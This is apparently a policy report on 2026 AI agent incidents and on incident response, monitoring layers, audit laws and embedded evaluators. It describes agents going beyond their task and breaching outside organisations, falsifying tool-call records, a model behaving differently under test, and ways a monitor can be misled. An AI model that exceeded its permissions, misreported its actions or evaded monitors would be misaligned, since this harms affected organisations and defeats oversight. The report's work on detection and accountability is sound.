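On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner left the machines connected to the live internet.

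The condition G(t) ⊆ G(0), which requires that an agent's access never grow, would not have detected this because the machines' initial access, G(0), already included the internet. Anthropic's mistake was about what G(0) contained. At OpenAI, the agents gained access they did not start with.

Anthropic could have found the error by trying to reach an outside address from each machine before the tests began, which should have failed. This check takes seconds and needs no knowledge of the model, and repeating it during the tests would also catch later network changes. A written statement from the partner would have been weaker evidence, because the partner could have misunderstood the arrangement too.

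Transcripts alone would also have been poor evidence in this case. A model that treats its environment as a simulation may describe its actions as simulated, and a reviewer who also thinks the environment is a simulation has no reason to object. The network's connection logs would show that the addresses were real.

### How long the victims waited

The incidents differ widely in how long the operator took to find out and to tell those affected.

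| Incident | When it happened | When the operator found out | When those affected heard | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July, from OpenAI | 9 days from the first intrusion |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Public disclosure on 30 July | At least 3 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI agents at the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | No date available | 10 September | 84 days |
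| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | About four months later | No date available | About four months to confirmation |
| False tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police | 18 July | About 28 September | No date available | 72 days to detection |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's detailed record of events. The delays in the last three rows are less reliable because they come from the TechRadar column, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga. The co-founder attributes the police figure to Anthropic but cites no source for the Medicare and Google figures.

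The delay between an event and a notice consists of the time before the operator discovers the event and the time it then takes to disclose it. The remedy depends on which was longer. An operator that takes 80 days to discover an intrusion needs better monitoring, while one that discovers it in a day and then waits 83 days to give notice has made a decision about disclosure. The 84-day delay for the Medicare portal could fit either case. For the police tip, all 72 days passed before Anthropic detected it.

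Long delays can also destroy the victim's evidence. According to the column, organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. An organisation that learns of an intrusion after 84 days would have six days to save the first records. After four months, those records would have been gone for about a month, and the organisation would have to rely on the AI company's account of what the agent did.

### The October practices

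On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued joint guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's required term for AI.) The ten practices are voluntary and are meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. An action counts as uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it, according to National Law Review.

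This definition would have helped on 27 June because the agents were already ignoring limits on their task, so OpenAI's staff would not have had to wait for harm to an outside company. The practices then call for the operator to shut down the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and investigate them too. Before restarting, the operator should confirm that its monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work, and that the improved controls would have caught the incident.

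For detection, the agencies name four layers to monitor. The right-hand column shows where evidence from OpenAI's incident would fit, which is an interpretation.

| Layer | What a monitor can record | Evidence at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reasoning and outputs | Agents' remarks that Hugging Face was out of scope |
| Harness | Tool calls and their results | Actions in the transcripts, some of them falsified |
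| Host | Programs, files and privileges on a machine | Signs of the administrator takeover found on 5 July |
| Network | Connections between machines | The scanning alert of 27 June |

An operator needs several layers of monitoring because any one of them can mislead. A falsified tool call might look normal in the harness record while the network record shows a connection that the call doesn't explain. The agencies also want operators to keep agents away from the monitors and their logs, and to test the monitors by attacking them. Operators can plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alert if an agent goes where it shouldn't.

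After an incident, people should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check the analysis. METR's investigation would not have met the second standard because GPT-5.6 Sol analysed transcripts of its own earlier runs. Using another company's model would have meant giving a competitor's software access to OpenAI's confidential transcripts, so a future agreement would need to permit this in advance.

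### Identity records and affected third parties

Mitiga's co-founder objects that the four layers leave out identity, meaning the tokens, permission grants and service accounts through which an agent acts on other systems. He argues that identity records are especially valuable because agents don't write them. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the point, but OpenAI's experience supports it. The 19 July alert was about identity-related requests, and the replaced credentials helped link the two investigations.

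The practices partly address identity by calling for least privilege and for revoking any credentials an agent has accessed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they also cite a NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. But they don't recommend monitoring identity as a separate layer, so an operator might not look at identity records until the clean-up. Adding identity as a fifth monitoring layer would fix this.

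In May, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises the workshop's findings, including a warning that network, endpoint and identity monitoring may all miss prompt injections and unauthorised actions. Ticket 311 would be an example of this gap.

The second part of the objection concerns organisations that agents break into. The column's author counts about 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and says about half reached an outside party. Those parties were not training or testing the agents involved, so they are not part of the document's main audience.

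He is right about the audience, but the document does give AI companies duties towards these organisations. The companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems the agent used only to reach others, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. OpenAI's exchange with Hugging Face on 20 July shows why sharing matters, because each side had only part of the evidence.

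The document offers much less guidance to an organisation that nobody has notified. It tells an AI company to revoke the credentials the company controls, which leaves the victim to find and revoke the rest. Its most practical suggestions for potential victims are to keep logs for longer, store them where agents can't reach them, and agree on notification terms with every supplier of agents. Hugging Face discovered its intrusion without a notice because it was monitoring its own systems. An organisation with poorer records might not have discovered the intrusion at all.

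He also criticises the definition of a control incident because it excludes actions that an attacker causes by prompt injection, so Ticket 311 would not qualify. The exclusion makes sense for classification, since existing guidance already covers attacks. But responders can't always tell at first whether someone planted an instruction, so they have to preserve the same evidence in both cases. NIST may eventually cover attacks and malfunctions in the same guide. It plans to update its main incident-response guide for AI and is considering a separate part for each, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

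### Why the incidents don't give a failure rate

The thirty disclosed incidents can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many agents ran, for how long and on what tasks. Mitiga's co-founder believes the true number of incidents is over 80, based on his own tally of company reports and other documented cases. The disclosed count also leaves out incidents that nobody found, so a company that searches its records carefully will report more than one that doesn't, even if their agents behave identically. The table of delays has the same bias, because undiscovered incidents have no delay to record.

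The 700 agents at Hugging Face can't be used to calculate a rate either, because they recruited and helped one another, which made the attack closer to one large failure than to 700 separate ones. The benchmark also contributed to the attack. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task and a reason to look for another way to succeed.

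Conditions in ordinary use are different. OpenAI later found that the production version of its harness and instructions could reduce the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging, but it is the company's own result on one benchmark. Such a reduction could still leave many incidents if customers run far more agents than OpenAI's researchers do.

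Agents can go beyond their task in everyday use. In August 2026, an AI assistant booked gym classes for an Australian user further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the user hadn't approved either step, and the assistant couldn't restore the other customer's place. A news report brought the case to light. Nobody knows how many similar cases go unnoticed. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, describe best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems after deployment as "nascent".

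## Independent audits, embedded evaluators and the law

METR and Redwood Research could read OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI chose the period they examined. Most outsiders don't get this access and must rely on what a company discloses. Several laws that passed or took effect in 2026 could change this, and AI companies have also made voluntary promises.

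### An annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) covers developers that build the most capable models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets these criteria, whichever is later.

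The law requires the developer to write, publish and carry out a safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the rules on it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects a framework must cover, including cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. Internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, not in a public product.

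The developer writes the framework and decides how demanding it is. A promise to "review severe alerts promptly" is easier to keep than a promise to pause the activity within 30 minutes. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that a developer must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. It would therefore be hard to weaken a promise quietly just before an audit, but the developer could still choose vague wording from the start.

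The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit as part of a shift from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to demonstrate that it works. SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports differ in much the same way. To test a rule about severe alerts, an auditor would need a list of the year's alerts and a record of what staff did about each one. At OpenAI, the records for 27 June, unlike the written procedure, would have shown that responders traced an alert to a test run and then let the run continue.

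The auditor must have access to all necessary materials and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, according to DLA Piper (2026). The auditor also can't have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. An audit summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the results.

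Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue, so the developer might worry more about an unfavourable published report.

SB 315 doesn't apply to the hypothetical company with the support desk, because it deploys an agent but doesn't develop frontier models. Federal law may replace the Illinois audit before it begins. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must identify equivalent or stricter federal audit requirements, as part of a process that lets developers comply with those instead. DLA Piper mentions one candidate, the draft Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers.

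### California, Brussels and Washington

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports.

Neither law seems to give an auditor a general right to enter a company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted in July that California's existing law on frontier developers doesn't require independent audits. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the 2025 version of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law requires. A register built on that definition would have little effect until California passed such a law.

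The 2025 version also let the public report an auditor's misconduct. This would be a useful check, because few readers of an audit report can tell whether the auditor did the work properly. The state agency in charge estimated that the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can demand documents from the provider. If those aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, even if the provider hasn't hired an evaluator. The provider must then give access to the model through an API or other technical means, and may have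 to give access to its source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

That is a much stronger right of access than any in the American laws. But the Commission has no fixed schedule for evaluations, so a provider could go years without one. The Commission would also be examining the model, and a customer's permissions, tools and logs are mostly outside it.

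Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that this left open who would fund the evaluators, what access they would have and whom they would report to.

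| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An auditor the developer hires | Verification organisations and registered auditors | The Commission or its experts | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| What they examine | Compliance with the framework rules | AI systems and models | A general-purpose model | Safety practices |
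| Access | All necessary materials | Depends on a contract or another law | Documents, the model and possibly source code | Left to the company |
| How often | Every year from 2028 | Depends on a contract or another law | When the Commission has grounds | Left to the company |
| Who pays | The developer | Depends on the contract | The Commission | Left open |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report | Depends on a contract or another law | No regular report | Left to the company |

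Authorities can also demand records after something has gone wrong. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers by early October. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages that no voluntary evaluator would see, but this usually happens long after the harm.

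### Promises of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made a similar promise and said evaluators would have "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator could follow a model's training, talk to the people who built it and look into their decisions, whereas an ordinary outside evaluator tests the model shortly before its release.

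Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, then announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

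Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, so Anthropic's terms seem to have improved during the talks. METR has the highest of three planned levels of access, and these terms don't extend to the lowest level, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table below compares their work with the two arrangements at Anthropic that Reuters describes in most detail. The details about OpenAI come mainly from statements by the company and the assessors, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

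| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, and conversations mainly with approved staff |
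| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second assessment not yet agreed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

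OpenAI's programme could produce valuable work, but it isn't what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

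Apollo's agreement limits what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees, and this limit could be important. If an employee tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alert, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The obvious place to look for independent evidence would be staff messages, which Apollo can't read. If OpenAI won't confirm the claim, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

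Thezvi also observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Another case like the June and July alerts before the Hugging Face attack could therefore fall outside all four.

METR's work on a different question shows what deeper access can achieve. In a report on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had received about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. After comparing public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, METR also judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Someone with only the public version couldn't have known this. (The investigation began before the September pledge,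 and Anthropic treats it as separate.)

### What independence would require

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for evaluators, including that they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward fit because Anthropic pays for its work and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a reason to keep a valuable partner happy. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

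Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. OpenAI's researchers are also the main audience for Goodfire's findings, so Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an auditor.

METR is funded by donations, which avoids the problem of fees, but it still depends on companies to invite it back. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before it was published (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this at the top of the post, which at least warned readers.

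The Illinois rule against financial interests leaves the same weakness, because an auditor who owns no shares still wants the client to hire her again next year. The same conflict arises when companies choose and pay their own financial auditors. A regulator could reduce it by assigning the auditor, or by requiring multiyear appointments that the developer can't end over a finding it dislikes.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would make it harder for evaluators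 to know whether employees had no problems to report or were keeping quiet about them.

METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Those terms would help with fear and secrecy, but they wouldn't stop a company from choosing the evaluator it expects to be most lenient.

### Certificates for deployed agents

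Embedded evaluators mostly study AI developers. A company that runs a support agent needs something it can show its own customers, and certification schemes provide it.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An accredited auditor reviews an applicant's controls, and testers try to make the agent fail, for example with prompt injections. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests at least every three months. The scheme therefore examines how the agent behaves as well as the design of the controls, but only in periodic test scenarios, which wouldn't necessarily reveal what the agent did on the day of ticket 311.

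The Cloud Security Alliance launched its STAR for AI programme in 2025. At the first level, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls. The second level adds certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Outside auditors grant these certificates for three years and return each year to check that the company still follows its procedures. They examine how the management system operates over time, which is different from testing whether one agent stayed within its task.

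A buyer should ask which agent and version the testers examined, how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded. A certificate that gives only the company's name could cover a different product from the one on offer.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some of those developers may have run tests without publishing them. The figures don't directly describe the thousands of less prominent agents, and they predate the incidents of 2026.

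### How far a clean test can go

Suppose a certificate reports that an agent completed 300 test tasks without a violation. If p is the true rate of violations and the tasks are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is

(1 − p)^n.

The highest violation rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the value of p at which the probability of n clean independent runs, (1 − p)^n, equals 0.05. For small rates, this is close to 3/n. With 300 clean runs, the upper bound is about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. An agent with a higher rate would have produced at least one violation in those runs more than 95 per cent of the time.

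| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | At 10,000 tasks a day | On the support desk, at 500 tickets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 violations a day | 5 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day | 1 every 2 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day | 1 every 20 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 10 days | 1 every 200 days |

These are upper bounds, and the agent may do far better, but the test can't show that it does. The support desk would need 600 days to handle 300,000 tickets, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. A single violation in 300 runs also raises the upper bound from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

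The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that reviewers catch every violation. If testers write 10 tickets and reword each one 30 times, they have 300 runs but perhaps only 10 independent tests. Ten clean tests are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26 per cent. If reviewers miss half of the violations, the bound from 300 apparently clean runs doubles to about 2 per cent.

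Even a large, careful sample covers only the kinds of task it was drawn from. If the company starts selling a new product, a tenth of the tickets might be about it. If the agent goes outside its task on a fifth of those, the overall rate is 2 per cent, even though every test last month was clean.

An attacker breaks the assumption more directly, because he doesn't pick tickets at random. If one unusual wording reliably makes the agent look up other customers, it might still never occur in 300,000 ordinary tickets, so the rate estimated from them would be below 1 in 100,000. An attacker who finds that wording can put it in every ticket he sends. Skilled testers can search for such wordings in advance, but if they find none, that result can't be converted into a rate, because it depends on their skill and time.

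The agent may also behave differently when it is being tested. In that case, adding more runs gives a more precise estimate of its behaviour under test but doesn't show how it behaves otherwise. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the specific test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that the results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents.

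Reviewing a random sample of real tickets after the agent has handled them shows how it behaves outside an artificial test. If the company takes a fresh sample every week, the review also keeps up with changes in the work. It is poor at finding rare attacks, so the company would also need to test the agent with deliberate attacks and enforce limits on what it can do. Real tickets also contain customers' information, which an outside auditor may have no right to see.

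### The case against wider access

Companies give trade secrets as a main reason for restricting evaluators. Facts about how a company trains its models can be both commercially valuable and important for judging risk. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November report for this reason. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up in AI development could give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

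This is a good argument for limiting publication, but a much weaker one for limiting what evaluators can see. METR saw the sensitive data and still published its main conclusions, but readers could not see all the evidence behind them. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR stated that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had commercial reasons to care about what was published. A regulator with access to the unredacted version could judge whether the redactions were justified.

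Security is a related concern because each additional person with access to unreleased models or security plans is another potential target for attackers. METR (2026) addresses this with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. OpenAI has its assessors work in a secure environment on its premises. Neither measure removes the risk, but companies already accept a similar risk whenever they hire an engineer.

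Customer privacy is harder to deal with. Anthropic can exclude customer data from METR's work because METR is mainly studying Anthropic. An auditor of the support desk needs customer data, since only the tickets show whether the agent's look-ups belonged to its task. The company could replace each customer's name with a consistent code. The auditor would then see that ticket 311 came from one customer and led to look-ups of 25 others, without learning who any of them were. But the text of a ticket can still identify its author, so someone at the company would have to check it before the auditor sees it, and that person could remove incriminating text.

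There may also be too few competent auditors. METR has recently investigated OpenAI's incident, embedded a team at Anthropic, agreed to assess an OpenAI training run and begun investigating Anthropic's own incidents. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also describes a pilot assessment of four developers. If one small organisation does this much of the work, a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about several companies at once.

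Money is part of the reason for the shortage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model, and the obvious customers are the companies they would be judging. A legal requirement creates steady demand, and Illinois has given auditors more than a year to prepare. The revenue threshold should also keep the number of audits small.

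Auditing deployed agents is a much bigger job than auditing frontier models, because far more companies run agents than build such models, and each combines its own tools, permissions and customer records. An auditor who has studied one company's support agent will still have to find out what the next company's agent can access.
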